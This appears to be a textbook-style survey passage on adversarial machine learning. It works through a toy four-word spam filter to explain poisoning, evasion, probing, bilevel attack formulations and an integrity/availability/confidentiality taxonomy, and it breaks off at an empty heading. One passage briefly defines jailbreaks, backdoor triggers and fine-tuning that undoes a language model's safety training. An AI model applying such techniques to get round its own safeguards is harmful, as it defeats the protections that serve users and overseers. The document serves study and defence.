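# Attacks on machine learning as a statistical learning problem: the attacker's objective and a classification by security violation, attacker capacity and attacker influence

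## Learning from data, and the assumption an attacker breaks

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and ways to withstand them. A learning system takes its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. To build a junk mail filter, programmers collect thousands of messages that people have already sorted into junk and wanted mail, and a training procedure picks the rule that best reproduces the sorting. Virus scanners, fraud detectors, image recognisers and the language models inside chatbots are all built with some version of this procedure. Statistical learning theory, which explains why the procedure works, assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same source and that nobody tampers with either, but a spammer has a motive to tamper with both.

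Researchers write an attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches for the change to the data that best achieves a goal. They also classify attacks by the security property they break, by what the attacker knows and can do, and by whether the attacker has access to the training data or only to the trained model. Both the optimisation problem and the classification build on the ordinary learning problem, which has no attacker.

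### Learning without an attacker

Supervised learning trains a model on cases already labeled with the right answer. Each case has a description x and a label y. For a spam filter, x records what is in the message, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. The training data D consist of n such pairs. The theory assumes that every pair in D, and every case the model is later applied to, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which is fixed but unknown. This is called the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed.

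A very small spam filter will serve as the example from here on. It looks for four words, "winner", "prize", "meeting" and "agenda", and sets x₁ to x₄ to 1 or 0 according to whether each word occurs. Then it computes a score:

$$f_w(x) = 2x_1 + 1.5x_2 - x_3 - 0.5x_4 - 1$$

The four weights and the final −1, known as the intercept, are the model parameters w. The filter flags a message when its score is above 0. A message with "winner" and "prize" scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the filter flags it. A message with "meeting" and "agenda" scores −2.5 and goes through.

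To compare one choice of w with another, the learner needs a loss L, a number that grows with the badness of a prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss: 1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise. The average loss over everything P could produce is the risk:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(y, f_w(x))\,]$$

This is the quantity the learner wants to make small, and nobody can compute it. As Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), P is unknown and the learner has only a sample from it. So the learner falls back on the average loss over that sample, the empirical risk:

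$$\hat R(w, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_w(x_i))$$

Take a training set of ten messages:

| Words present | Score | Decision | Spam in D | Wanted mail in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winner, prize | 2.5 | flag | 4 | 0 |
| prize | 0.5 | flag | 1 | 1 |
| meeting, agenda | −2.5 | let through | 0 | 3 |
| none of the four | −1 | let through | 0 | 1 |

The filter misclassifies one of the ten messages, a wanted one that mentions a prize (a school's prize day, say), so its empirical risk is 0.1. No other weights would do better on these ten, because one spam message and one wanted message have the same x.

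Training programs usually swap the zero-one loss for a smooth one, since a count of mistakes changes in jumps and it is hard to tell from it which way to adjust w. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f_w(x))), is a common choice. It charges about 0.08 for the spam that scores 2.5 and about 0.97 for the wrongly flagged prize-day message. Most programs also add a penalty for complexity and minimise

$$\hat R(w, D) + \lambda\,\rho(w)$$

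where ρ(w) is often the sum of the squared weights (7.5 in the example) and λ sets how much the penalty counts. This is regularisation. It guards against overfitting, the extreme case of which is a lookup table that memorises every training message and has nothing useful to offer on a new one.

### Why a low training error carries over

By the law of large numbers, the error rate of a filter fixed before seeing any data approaches its true error rate as the sample grows. But the learner picks its filter after looking at D, and might pick one that did well by luck. The theory therefore needs a stronger property, uniform convergence, which Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. It means that, with high probability, the empirical risks of all filters in the class are simultaneously close to their true risks. He nicknames the result "what you see is what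 you get".

The four yes-or-no features in the example allow 16 different messages, and so at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different filters. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any one filter's training error on n messages differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying this by 65,536 gives a bound that covers all the filters at once. By that bound, 2,956 messages are enough to keep every filter's gap within five percentage points with 95% probability, while 738 are enough for one filter fixed in advance. With the ten messages in the table, the same calculation allows a gap of 0.86, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A richer class of filters needs even more data, and this is the core of Sterkenburg's case for trading some fit for simplicity.

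The bound holds for every possible P, so the learner need not know what spam is like or how common it is. But the bound requires the training sample and future cases to come from the same distribution. If later messages come from a different distribution, the bound guarantees nothing about the error on them, whether the learner trained on 2,956 messages or three million.

People doubted the assumption long before they thought about attackers. Sterkenburg cites one statistician who finds it quite realistic in some settings and another who is more sceptical, and he counts shifts between training and use as a threat to the idea of a "true" risk. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explains that learners designed to track drift do not account for a spammer, because they let the source of the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. *From Approximation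 to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a guarantee of robustness may need a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker can do, and that natural shift does not imply one.

No message in the table contains both "prize" and "meeting". If P hardly ever produces such a message, misclassifying it adds almost nothing to the filter's risk, and the training data do little to determine how the filter classifies it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, use the term blind spots for regions with little training data, which training can assign to either class with little effect on its objective. Ordinary drift may or may not produce inputs in a blind spot, but an attacker deliberately looks for one.

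### Where an attacker can enter

Attacks through the training data are called poisoning. They are possible against many spam filters because the filters retrain at intervals on incoming mail, and anyone can send mail. Suppose a spammer sends junk stuffed with "meeting" and "agenda". Users correctly mark it as spam, and at the next retraining the weights on those two words rise until the filter starts flagging real invitations. The learner has still minimised the loss on D, but part of D no longer comes from P, and messages that one person wrote to a plan are hardly independent of each other. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a filter of this sort, useless with access to 1% of its training messages. Constant retraining is the usual way to handle drift, but Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine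 Learning Be Secure?* that it may make poisoning easier.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the **test inputs**, so D is clean and w is unchanged. Suppose the proportions in the table are the true ones in P, so that the filter's risk is 0.1. If every spammer drops "winner" and writes messages containing "prize", "meeting" and "agenda", each message scores 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −1 and gets through. The filter then misses all the spam, which is half of the mail, and still blocks the prize-day message. Its error rate on incoming mail is 60%, worse than random guessing, while its training error is still 0.1.

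A spammer could also write "you have won a cash reward" and use none of the four words. That message also scores −1, and no choice of weights can help, because it has the same features as any harmless message without the four words. Biggio and Roli point out that whenever an attacker's case has the same features as a legitimate one, no learning algorithm can tell them apart, and the designer has to find better features. For this reason, Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) lists measuring messages and selecting features as separate stages open to attack, alongside choosing a model, training and prediction.

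An attacker who can send messages and see which ones bounce learns something from each. In the example, "winner" with "meeting" scores 0 and gets through, while "winner" with "agenda" scores 0.5 and bounces. These two messages show that "meeting" does more than "agenda" to make spam look innocent. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a system that replies "Request denied", which lets an attacker map out what the system accepts. The attacker's goal may also be the information itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes attackers who use a filter's responses to infer confidential facts that went into its training.

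Probing can leave D and everyone else's messages unchanged, so the i.i.d. assumption may still hold and the risk may stay the same. Risk measures only mistakes, so a theory of attacks has to add a term for what correct answers reveal to the attacker.

### The early history

Researchers first studied these problems in areas where they already faced opponents. Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam in 2004, though they mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed a spam conference at MIT that one learned filter could be used to find words to add to a message to get it past another.

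That August, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering mathematically as a game in which the filter is penalized for its mistakes and the spammer for each change to a message. Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method, which adds up evidence word by word much as the four-word filter does. Their test data held 2,412 wanted messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In the setting that penalized blocking a wanted message ten times as heavily as missing a spam, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spams. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter built to expect this spammer missed 93 and blocked no wanted mail. The recovery is impressive but depends on strong assumptions. Each side knew the other's penalties, the spammer knew the filter's learned probabilities, and nobody had tampered with the training data.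 In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption and gave efficient methods for a spammer to learn enough about a linear filter to attack it.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked a broader question in the title of their paper, "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" They considered whether an attacker could train an intrusion detector, software that watches network traffic for break-ins, to let a particular attack through by feeding it the right traffic, or could make it so unreliable that the administrators switch it off. They proposed defences, including regularisation, but called that part of the paper speculative. Their more lasting contribution was a classification of attacks, which Huang and colleagues and later Biggio and Roli extended.

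Until then, nearly all poisoning work had concerned fairly simple learners. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked one of the most respected classifiers of the time, which draws its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples of each class. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the aim is to make the trained classifier misclassify as many test cases as possible without altering the test cases themselves, which reverses Dalvi's set-up. On images of handwritten digits, a single planted example raised the error to between 15% and 20%, according to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The attacker is assumed to know the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov concede that knowing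 the training data is generally unrealistic. They present the result as a worst case and suggest that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same source.

In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as hard as they could, but got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version. They guessed that the nonlinearity gave protection. Biggio and colleagues disproved this the same year. They used the gradient of the classifier's score, which shows how to change an input so that the score falls fastest, to evade both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Their altered inputs included images of digits.

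In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for recognising objects misclassify images with changes too slight for a person to see. They were trying to understand what the networks had learned, not to attack them, and expected that an image would have to change visibly before its label did. The finding prompted more than 150 preprints in two years, by Biggio and Roli's count, and many of them took 2014 as the beginning of the field.

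Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that this research began in 2014, and the dates support them. Biggio has a stake in the claim because he did some of the earlier work, but the dates can be checked independently. The work on spam filters appeared in 2004, a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial settings in 2007, and the poisoning of support vector machines dates from 2012. Wide attention began in 2014, along with the study of attacks on deep networks for vision.

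Because of the wrong date, newcomers rediscovered methods that security researchers already had, such as attacking a substitute model first and then using the result against the real one. Some defences failed for the same reason. One of them, distillation, was defeated by an attack through a substitute model, an idea that Biggio and colleagues had already tried in 2013. Newcomers also took from the image work the notion that an attack should change its input as little as possible. That suited Szegedy, who wanted to find out how sensitive the networks were. A spammer doesn't need the smallest change that works, and will make any change that still lets the message sell something.

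## The attacker's goal written as an optimisation problem

A spammer who rewords a message and a spammer who sends junk to spoil a filter's next retraining are both picking, out of the things they can do, the one that serves them best. Biggio and Roli write that choice as one equation. The allowed set Φ holds every action open to the attacker, K is what the attacker knows about the system, and the objective A gives each action a score. The best attack a* is the action with the highest score:

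$$a^\star \in \arg\max_{a\in\Phi} A(a, K)$$

"Arg max" means the action that gives the maximum, not the maximum value itself. In Biggio and Roli's version, an action is always a set of altered cases, such as reworded messages or planted training examples.

The equation can be this short because the learner is hidden inside A. A reworded message is worth something to the spammer only if a particular filter lets it through, and that filter came out of training, perhaps on data the spammer had touched. Write D_a for the training data as they stand after action a, and w(a) for the parameters that training returns on D_a. The problem then has two lines:

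$$\max_{a\in\Phi}\; A(a, w(a)) \quad\text{where}\quad w(a)\in\arg\min_{w}\; \hat R(w, D_a)+\lambda\rho(w)$$

The second line is ordinary regularised learning. The learner minimises its loss, and the attacker must accept the resulting model. K determines how accurately the attacker can compute the second line. A spammer who has never seen D must train a filter on substitute data, and the best action against that filter may not be the best against the real one.

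For a neural network, the "arg min" is an idealisation. Training stops short of the minimum and its result depends on a random starting point, so it is safer to read w(a) as whatever the training program returns. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, think it is hard even to write down an explicit training objective for most complicated models, and they develop their own version for a simple method that sorts unlabeled points into groups. They also point out that tampering can move the parameters without changing any decision. If poisoned data lowered the weight on "prize" from 1.5 to 1.2, the four-word filter would still treat all ten of its training messages as before. An objective that counts mistakes would not change either, so attackers, like learners, often prefer a smooth loss.

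### What the attacker touches

Suppose the action leaves the training data alone. Then D_a is D, w(a) is the same w whatever the attacker does, and the second line drops out. What remains is evasion, a search for one good input. Take the spam with "winner" and "prize", which the filter scores at 2.5. Let the spammer change at most two of the four words, and require "prize" to stay, since the message has to sell something. The attack is

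$$\max_{x'\in\{0,1\}^4}\; -f_w(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad x'_2=1,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^4 |x'_i-x_i|\le 2$$

with x = (1, 1, 0, 0). The objective is the filter's score with its sign reversed, and the two constraints make up Φ. Seven messages satisfy them.

If the action does change the training data, both lines stay, and the result is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested in another. Suppose the spammer sends ten messages that users will mark as spam, each with any combination of the four words. There are 3,268,760 different batches to choose from. Biggio and Roli's usual objective for such an attack is the retrained model's loss on clean messages that the attacker has set aside, so to score a batch exactly the spammer must train a filter on it. With thousands of words instead of four, there are too many batches to try them all. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*,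 calls these problems extremely difficult in general, and notes that researchers tend to assume a well-behaved learning problem to make progress.

An attacker who is after information changes neither. The action is then a set of queries q together with a rule g that turns the answers into a guess, and the score is the chance that the guess is right:

$$\max_{(q,g)\in\Phi}\; \Pr\,[\,g(f_w(q)) = s\,]$$

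Here s is the secret. The pair of probes that compared "meeting" with "agenda" is an example, where s is which word does more to make spam look innocent. The guess is certain to be right for any linear filter that gives the same two answers.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular case was in the training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write this as a search for the classifier g whose output is closest to the true answer. The attacker doesn't know the true answer, so they cannot compute this objective and have to practise on another model for which the answers are known. Wang and Luan's formula for model inversion, the reconstruction of inputs like those in the training data, has a similar gap. The attacker can compute the quantity to be minimised, which is the distance between the model's output and a chosen target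 plus a penalty for unrealistic inputs. But the formula also requires the result to match the training data, and an outsider cannot check that constraint.

A prober may also choose each query after seeing the last answer, so that a becomes a plan instead of a fixed set of inputs. Biggio and Roli say other types of attack can take their general form, but they work out only evasion and poisoning, which they find fit it more closely. That seems right, since a spammer can usually find out whether a message got through, while someone guessing at a medical record in D may never learn whether the guess was correct.

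### Who moves first

In poisoning, the attacker acts before the model is trained. Game theorists call the side that commits first the leader and the side that responds the follower, so the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower. The learner's training procedure does not account for the attacker.

At test time the order is reversed. The filter is already installed when the spammer sits down to write, so the learner leads. The evasion problem above, with its fixed w, is the follower's half of this game. A designer who expects evasion can try to solve the whole of it before installing anything:

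$$\min_w\; F(w, a(w)) \quad\text{where}\quad a(w)\in\arg\max_{a\in\Phi} A(a,w)$$

F is the learner's loss on the data after the attacker has modified them. This is again a bilevel problem, but now training is the outer problem and the attack is the inner one. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer) models spam filtering this way. In a Stackelberg game, the follower, here the attacker, sees the leader's move before choosing.

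The amount of spam that gets through can depend on who chooses first. Suppose that every spam contains "winner" and "prize", that the filter can look for only one of the two words, and that the spammer can drop only one without making the message ineffective. If the filter chooses first and the spammer can see its choice, the spammer drops that word and all the spam gets through. If the spammer chooses first, the filter looks for the remaining word and catches all the spam. If neither can see the other's choice, the best either can do is choose a word by tossing a coin, and half the spam gets through on average.

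Real cases fall somewhere between these. A spammer writes after the filter is in place, but mail providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences, so a model where the follower sees everything is pessimistic for the learner. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) let both sides choose at once and looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own.

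Dalvi and colleagues used yet another order of moves. Their filter first trains as if nobody were attacking, the spammer finds the best plan against that filter, and the filter then adapts to the plan. They assume that the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt, so part of the adapted filter's success must come from moving last.

A follower may also have several equally good moves, and then the leader's result depends on which one the follower picks. In the ten training messages, for example, "prize" on its own appears once in spam and once in wanted mail, so a filter makes one mistake in ten whether it flags the word or lets it through. A learner that only counts mistakes could return either filter, and a poisoner can't be sure which. With the logistic loss and a penalty on squared weights, the minimum is unique, so there is no tie.

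*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) explains two ways to settle ties between the follower's equally good moves. The optimistic assumption is that the follower picks the move that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic assumption is that it picks the worst. The optimistic assumption is reasonable when the learner follows, because a training program is not designed to thwart the poisoner. When the spammer follows, a cautious designer makes the pessimistic assumption. Brückner and Scheffer had avoided ties by penalising the spammer more for larger changes, which left a single best move. Benfield and colleagues removed this penalty and got more accurate predictions on later e-mails and product reviews.

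It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the treatment of ties, because Benfield and colleagues also changed how the spammer produces data, letting it choose a distribution and draw messages from it. In addition, the ties in their proof are pairs of settings that generate exactly the same message, so the choice between them makes no difference to a filter.

### When the attacker's gain is the learner's loss

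So far the learner has had its loss F and the attacker a separate objective A. Suppose the attacker wants nothing except the learner's mistakes, so that A equals F. The attacker's best reply to any w is then, by definition, the action that makes F largest, and the designer's bilevel problem shrinks to a min-max:

$$\min_w\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in\Phi(x_i)} L(y_i, f_w(x'))$$

The learner minimises the robust risk on the training data, which is the average loss when each example is replaced by the worst version of it that the attacker could have produced. The game is zero-sum, so if the attacker has several best moves, they all give the learner the same loss and it does not matter which one the attacker chooses.

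An example shows the harm the assumption can do when it is false. Suppose the spammer can delete any words, including "prize", but add none. An opponent who only wants the filter to fail deletes "winner" and "prize" from every spam. The blank messages score −1 and pass, and the four-word filter's error rises from 0.1 to 0.6. A stricter filter flags every message that contains neither "meeting" nor "agenda". Of the ten messages, it wrongly blocks two, the one about the prize day and the one with none of the four words. Deletions can't get any spam past it, so its error is 0.2 with or without the attack. None of the 65,536 possible filters has a lower robust error. This is because a filter that passes blank messages, or messages with only "prize", can let all five spams through after deletions, and a filter that flags both kinds blocks those two wanted messages.

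But a blank message sells nothing, so a spammer who wants sales, and for whom rewriting takes some effort, will not send one. Deleting only "winner" doesn't help either, because "prize" alone scores 0.5 and the four-word filter still flags the message. This spammer therefore leaves the messages as they are.

| Error rate of | No attack | Spammer who wants errors | Spammer who wants sales |
|---|---|---|---|
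| the four-word filter | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| the strict filter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The min-max designer installs the strict filter, blocking one more of every ten wanted messages, to stop an attack that this spammer would never make. Benfield and colleagues report that Brückner and Scheffer made the same criticism. A fraudster's goal of profiting from stolen account details is not simply the opposite of a mail provider's goal of sorting mail correctly.

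Vorobeychik thinks people make too much of the distinction between attackers who want to cause errors and those with other goals. He discusses it in the context of strategic classification, the study of people who adapt to a decision rule, such as applicants who pay for test preparation because a college's formula rewards high scores. The applicants aren't trying to cause errors, but the mathematics is nearly identical. He gives two reasons for not worrying that the game isn't zero-sum. First, maximising error was only ever a stand-in for what attackers want, and it has worked well. Second, adversarial training, which alternates between generating attacks and retraining on them, works with attacks from any source, including a model that imitates human attackers.

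His second reason supports the training procedure, not the min-max formula. A designer who draws the attacks from a model of what spammers do has gone back to a separate A and is solving the bilevel problem. The first reason is stronger when nobody knows the attacker's motives, since a filter with low robust risk is safe against every attacker limited to Φ, whatever that attacker wants. The strict filter blocks one extra message to get this safety.

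### Other general formulas

Dalvi and colleagues put the attacker's limits in a different place. In the notation used here, their spammer solves

$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,u(f_w(a(x)),y) - W(x,a(x))\,]$$

where a(x) is the rewritten version of message x, u is what the spammer earns from the filter's decision, and W is the cost of the rewriting. Φ sets a limit, whereas W sets a price. A spammer who may change two words will change both if that helps at all. If instead each change costs 2 and a delivered spam earns 5 more than a blocked one, the spammer will pay for two changes but not for three, and will leave alone any message that needs more. Only with prices does the formula explain why some spam arrives undisguised.

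The filter in Dalvi's game also has costs, including one for each feature it measures, so the game can be used to judge whether a defence is worth having. But solving the game can take a lot of computation. With only four words, there are 16 possible messages, 65,536 possible filters and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rewriting plans, each of which specifies a rewriting for every message. Dalvi and colleagues prove that when every change either costs one unit or is impossible, an equilibrium always exists and can be found fairly quickly. Even then, both sides would need the exact probability of every message. The game does not cover poisoning, because the attacker can alter only test cases.

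Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, bring together attacks that researchers had studied apart, and add up three penalties that the attacker wants to keep small:

$$\min_{x_\varepsilon,\,w_\varepsilon}\; S + C + I$$

S is large when the tampering is conspicuous, C when the model gets ordinary inputs wrong, and I when the model fails to give the attacker's chosen answer on the tampered input x_ε. Here the attacker can choose the model's parameters, w_ε, which covers attacks that bypass the data, such as flipping bits in the memory of a phone that runs the model. The two-line form above cannot describe such an attack without stretching the meaning of w(a), because its parameters can come only from training.

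The same freedom makes the formula imprecise about poisoning. Someone who plants images in a public dataset chooses the images but has to accept whatever parameters training produces. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss backdoors, which are behaviours that planted data teach a model to show when a trigger appears, but their general formula lists x_ε and w_ε side by side as if the attacker picked both. C also excludes attackers who want to make the model useless on ordinary inputs, as a spammer might want to do to a filter, and none of the three terms measures whether an attacker has learned a secret.

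Wang and Luan classify attacks by the direction of flow between data and models. Data-to-model attacks include poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, in which the attacker uses a small extra dataset to undo a model's safety training. Wang and Luan write this group as a bilevel problem, constrained so that the malicious data resemble the clean data. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its safety training forbids, are the special case in which the model's parameters are fixed, so they count as evasion in the sense used here. Model-to-data attacks recover training information, model-to-model attacks copy a model through its answers, and data-to-data attacks strip protection such as watermarks from a file. The target of a data-to-data attack may not be a learned model, and neither Biggio and Roli's worked cases nor the other two formulas cover this group.

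The flows also make it natural to ask how attacks combine. Wang and Luan note that poisoning can make membership inference easier. A copied model can also help an attacker craft inputs against the original, while in one experiment a backdoor made a model harder to copy. An objective that scores a single action doesn't easily capture such chains. But the survey's general formula for model-to-data attacks is x_info = G(f), where G is whatever procedure the attacker uses, so there is nothing to maximise until G is specified. The survey also leaves out costs for the attacker and defender, and it sets classical evasion aside because others have covered it.

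### Whether anyone can know the attacker's objective

All these formulas assume that the attacker's goal can be written down, and all but the loosest also assume that the attacker acts optimally. Dalvi and colleagues called optimal play "highly unrealistic" in their setting, and warned that standard game theory does not cover how to play against someone who falls short of it. Biggio and Roli write that learning against an adversary, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules, and that real attackers may have an entirely different objective from the one assumed. They suggest checking the assumed objective against attacks that actually happen.

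Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try to infer these parts of the formula from observed attacks. They describe an attacker by its belief about the model, its capability and its objective, which correspond to K, Φ and A. They then search for the belief, capability and objective under which the best attack would come closest to the observed one.

For linear models, searching for the optimisation problem that explains an observed attack provably can't single out the true attacker. Whatever any two parts of the problem are, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. For example, a spam message in which only the word "winner" has been deleted could come from a spammer who knows the weights but can make only one change, and chooses the one that lowers the score most. It could also come from a spammer who could rewrite the whole message but believes that the filter looks only for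 "winner".

The experiments agree with the proof. On linear models, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but resembled the true attackers less as the number of features grew. The score for recovering the attacker's capability, where 1 means as good as knowing the truth and 0 means no better than the starting guess, fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, even with some extra information about its structure. More observations of a linear model don't help much, since the best attack is often the same for every input. On slightly curved models, where the best attack varies with the input, Choi and colleagues recovered capability and objective almost exactly on synthetic data. The attacker's beliefs remained hard to recover, with a score of about 0.5 on a twelve-feature problem with either 100 or 5,000 attacks.

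An inaccurate estimate of the attacker can still be good enough for defence. Choi and colleagues retrained models against the inferred attacker and compared the improvement with that from retraining against the true one. When they inferred the attacker's beliefs, the models gained 89% to 100% of the possible improvement. On a set of handwritten digits the figure was 95% to 97%, although the inferred beliefs were hardly closer to the truth than the starting guess. When they inferred the objective, the models gained 72% to 105%, against 15% to 20% for a control given no attacks. But the possible improvement was often small, at two to seven percentage points in the model's probability for the correct answer on the classification tasks. For capability, the possible improvement was generally too small to test.

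This is decent evidence that a defender can do without knowing the attacker's true motives, at least against an attacker who fits the formula. Choi and colleagues assume that the defender knows the mathematical form of the attacker's problem and lacks only the numbers, and that it has the original version of each attacked input. But a mail provider never sees the message a spammer would have sent if there were no filter. The experiments also used simulated attackers with known settings, so they don't show how well the method would work against people who are careless or change their minds. Two attackers who behave the same way now may also behave differently after the defence changes. If the filter stops giving weight to "winner", the spammer who knew the weights will move on to another word, while the mistaken one will go on deleting "winner".

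## Security violation: integrity, availability and confidentiality

The damage a spammer does usually shows which property of the filter the spammer attacked, even when the spammer's exact objective is unknown. Computer security has long distinguished three such properties: integrity (the system's results are correct), availability (people can use the system when they need it) and confidentiality (the system does not reveal secret information). *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed building the attacker's objective A from the property under attack and the number of cases the attacker cares about.

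### An objective for each property

An attack on integrity makes chosen cases come out wrong while everything else goes on working. Let T be the set of cases the attacker cares about, a(x) the form of case x after the attack (x itself if the attacker leaves it alone) and L the zero-one loss. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{a\in\Phi}\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} L\big(y, f_{w(a)}(a(x))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(w(a))\le R(w)+\delta$$

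The sum is the error rate on the chosen cases. The constraint allows the risk on ordinary cases to rise by at most δ, because someone would soon repair a filter that suddenly failed everywhere. In an evasion attack w never changes, so the constraint always holds. Suppose T contains only the spam message with "winner" and "prize", which scores 2.5. If the spammer drops "winner" and adds "meeting", the score falls to −0.5 and the message gets through, while the filter treats everyone else's mail as before.

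An attack on availability aims at the service as a whole. Users want a right answer soon enough to be of use, and the attacker tries to make such answers rare:

$$\min_{a\in\Phi}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\text{the answer on } x \text{ is right and arrives within time } \tau\,]$$

Errors and delay both lower this probability, and so does cost when the owner has to ration the service to pay for it. The obvious way to lower it for a spam filter is to cause errors. Suppose a spammer's junk mail containing "meeting" and "agenda" has changed the weights on those words from −1 and −0.5 to +1 and +0.5. An invitation with both words now scores 0.5, and the filter blocks it. The filter now blocks four of the five wanted messages in the ten-message training table, and its error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It still catches every spam message, so the spammer hasn't gained anything yet. Huang and colleagues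 expect the spammer to gain later, when the annoyed user switches the filter off. They also imagine a business owner who wants a competitor's filter to block customers' orders and doesn't need any spam delivered.

Confidentiality is about what the attacker knows before and after the attack. Let s be the secret, which may be anything that depends on D or w, and let H be the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If N possibilities are equally likely, H is log₂ N. The attacker chooses the queries q whose answers remove the most uncertainty:

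$$\max_{q\in\Phi}\; H(s)-H(s\mid \text{answers to } q)$$

Suppose an attacker wants the weights of the four-word filter, and knows only that it adds up weights and compares the total with zero. Of the 65,536 possible filters, 1,882 work this way. If they all seem equally likely, the attacker's uncertainty is 10.9 bits. The two probes that compared "meeting" with "agenda" leave 416 candidates, or 8.7 bits. Sixteen probes, one for each possible message, would identify the right candidate but not the exact weights, because a filter with 1.4 instead of 1.5 on "prize" makes the same sixteen decisions. If the filter also returned its score, five messages would be enough to find all five numbers.

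A long run of odd queries may get the sender blocked. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore describe an attacker who tries to learn one specific secret, such as the fingerprint a certain user has registered with a biometric system, in as few queries as possible.

### Which cases, and which mistake

Two further choices change the formulas. The first is specificity, the size of T. In a targeted attack, T holds one case or a few, like the single spam message above. In an indiscriminate attack, T is a broad class, such as all spam, and the attacker does not care which members get through. Huang and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous spectrum. For confidentiality, specificity depends on whether the attacker wants a particular person's record or anyone's.

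The other choice is the type of error, and it matters only when there are at least three classes, since a two-way filter has only one wrong answer to give. Suppose a mail program sorts messages into inbox, promotions and spam by computing a score for each and taking the highest. Biggio and Roli call an attack error-generic if any wrong class will do, and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. With k the true class and t the class the attacker wants, the two objectives are

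$$\text{generic:}\;\; \max_{x'\in\Phi}\Big[\max_{l\neq k} f_l(x')-f_k(x')\Big]\qquad \text{specific:}\;\; \max_{x'\in\Phi}\Big[f_t(x')-\max_{l\neq t} f_l(x')\Big]$$

Each is a gap between scores, and the attack succeeds when the gap is positive. Take a spam that the spammer can reword in two ways:

| Version | Inbox | Promotions | Spam | Generic gap | Gap for inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
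| rewording 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| rewording 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the generic objective, the attacker chooses rewording 1, which is classified as promotions by a wide margin, but few people will read it there. A spammer who wants to reach the inbox has to choose rewording 2, which has a much narrower margin.

Poisoning can also be error-generic or error-specific. The usual objective, a high loss on clean messages after retraining, is error-generic. An error-specific poisoner relabels those messages with the labels they want the model to output, and minimises the loss. Messages that the poisoner doesn't care about can keep their true labels, so that minimising the loss also keeps the filter accurate on them, which is the purpose of the constraint in the integrity formula.

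Researchers use the word "targeted" in two senses, which causes much confusion. To Huang and colleagues, a targeted attack aims at particular cases. In much of the later work on images, it aims at a particular wrong class. An attack that uses one pattern to make a robot classify any object as a cup is indiscriminate in the first sense and targeted in the second. A spammer who wants one message out of the spam folder, and does not care where it goes, is making an attack that is targeted only in the first sense. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use both senses in their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their targeted evasion attacks, the attacker chooses the wrong class, and in their targeted poisoning attacks, the attacker chooses a few victims.

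### Competing definitions

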